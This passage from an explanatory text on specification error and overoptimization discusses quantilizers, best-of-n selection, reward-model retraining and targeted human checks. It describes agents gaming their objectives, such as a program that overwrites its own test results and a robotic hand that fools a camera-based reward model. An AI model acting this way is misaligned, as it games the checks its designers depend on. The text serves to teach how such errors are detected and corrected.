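The 10,000 programs have a correlation of 0.995. With q = 1%, the formula guarantees an average V of at least about 1.7, and the quantilizer's actual average is 2.6. With q = 0.1%, the guarantee falls to 0.5. For an agent that always picks the highest score, the guarantee is −4.0, which is what the designer gets. A high correlation therefore protects her only while the agent's behaviour stays fairly close to the behaviour on which she measured the correlation.

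All three limits on optimization leave the faulty program's score at 6. If the designer increases the optimization pressure, trains a stronger agent, or removes the limit because everything has gone well so far, the agent will choose the faulty program.

### New evidence and a revised objective

To correct specification error, a designer needs information about V for the options that her agent now prefers. In the program example, she would need about 5,000 checks on average to find the faulty program by checking at random, but only one if she checks the program the agent picked. She can then stop programs from overwriting their own results and run the search again. The agent will pick a program worth about 3.85, a value she could not have reached with any choice of q or stopping point.

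If fifty programs overwrote their results in this way, excluding one winner at a time could take fifty rounds, while correcting the test would deal with all fifty at once. Similarly, an owner who learns that her latest hire took a coaching course can do more by changing the exam so that coaching no longer helps than by marking down one applicant. A revised objective may have other faults, though, and the agent's next winner is again the most informative place to look for them.

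Checking only at the end can reveal an error too late to prevent the loss. The gardener who extrapolated from his first few doses would lose a season's extra harvest by using 20 units of fertilizer. If he had tried 6 units first, his formula would have predicted 51 extra kilos and he would have got 42, enough to show that the harvest doesn't rise in a straight line with the dose. Gradual checks wouldn't have helped the firm with the wind turbine, because the turbine works perfectly until the speed at which it shuts down.

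The same applies to reward models. In the example from Gans, the worst of three answers made up 2% of the language model's output before training, so only about 4% of random pairs would compare it with a better answer. Once training has raised its share to half of the output, half of random pairs would make that comparison. Labels collected at that stage are therefore far more informative about the fault, which a small change in the reward's weights would correct.

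Some developers do this by collecting new human judgements during training and periodically retraining the reward model. Coste and colleagues tested only fixed reward models, and left open whether ensembles would help as much if developers kept retraining them. Karwowski and colleagues suggest a way to decide when new information is worth collecting. The agent could optimize an initial estimate of the reward until their stopping rule applied, ask for more information about the true reward and then continue. In the speed and maintainability example, it would stop at the corner and ask whether further speed was worth the loss of maintainability. This could recover much of the value lost by stopping early, though they explored the idea only briefly.

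With best-of-n selection, a developer can use fresh judgements more simply by increasing n in steps, having people judge the winners at each step, and stopping when the judgements no longer improve. In the program example, she would stop at around 500 draws, with an average V of 2.7. If she compares many values of n and keeps the one with the best judgements, the optimizer's curse applies to that choice too, so she needs another set of prompts to measure how well it performs.

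New judgements help only if they are better evidence about V than the old ones. Wang and colleagues warn in their 2026 survey that repeatedly adapting a model and its evaluator to each other often makes them converge on shared blind spots. If people judged the robotic hand from the same camera angle, more judgements would reinforce the reward model's error of treating the hand as if it were grasping the ball. To correct the error, someone would have to move the camera or check whether the hand could lift the ball.
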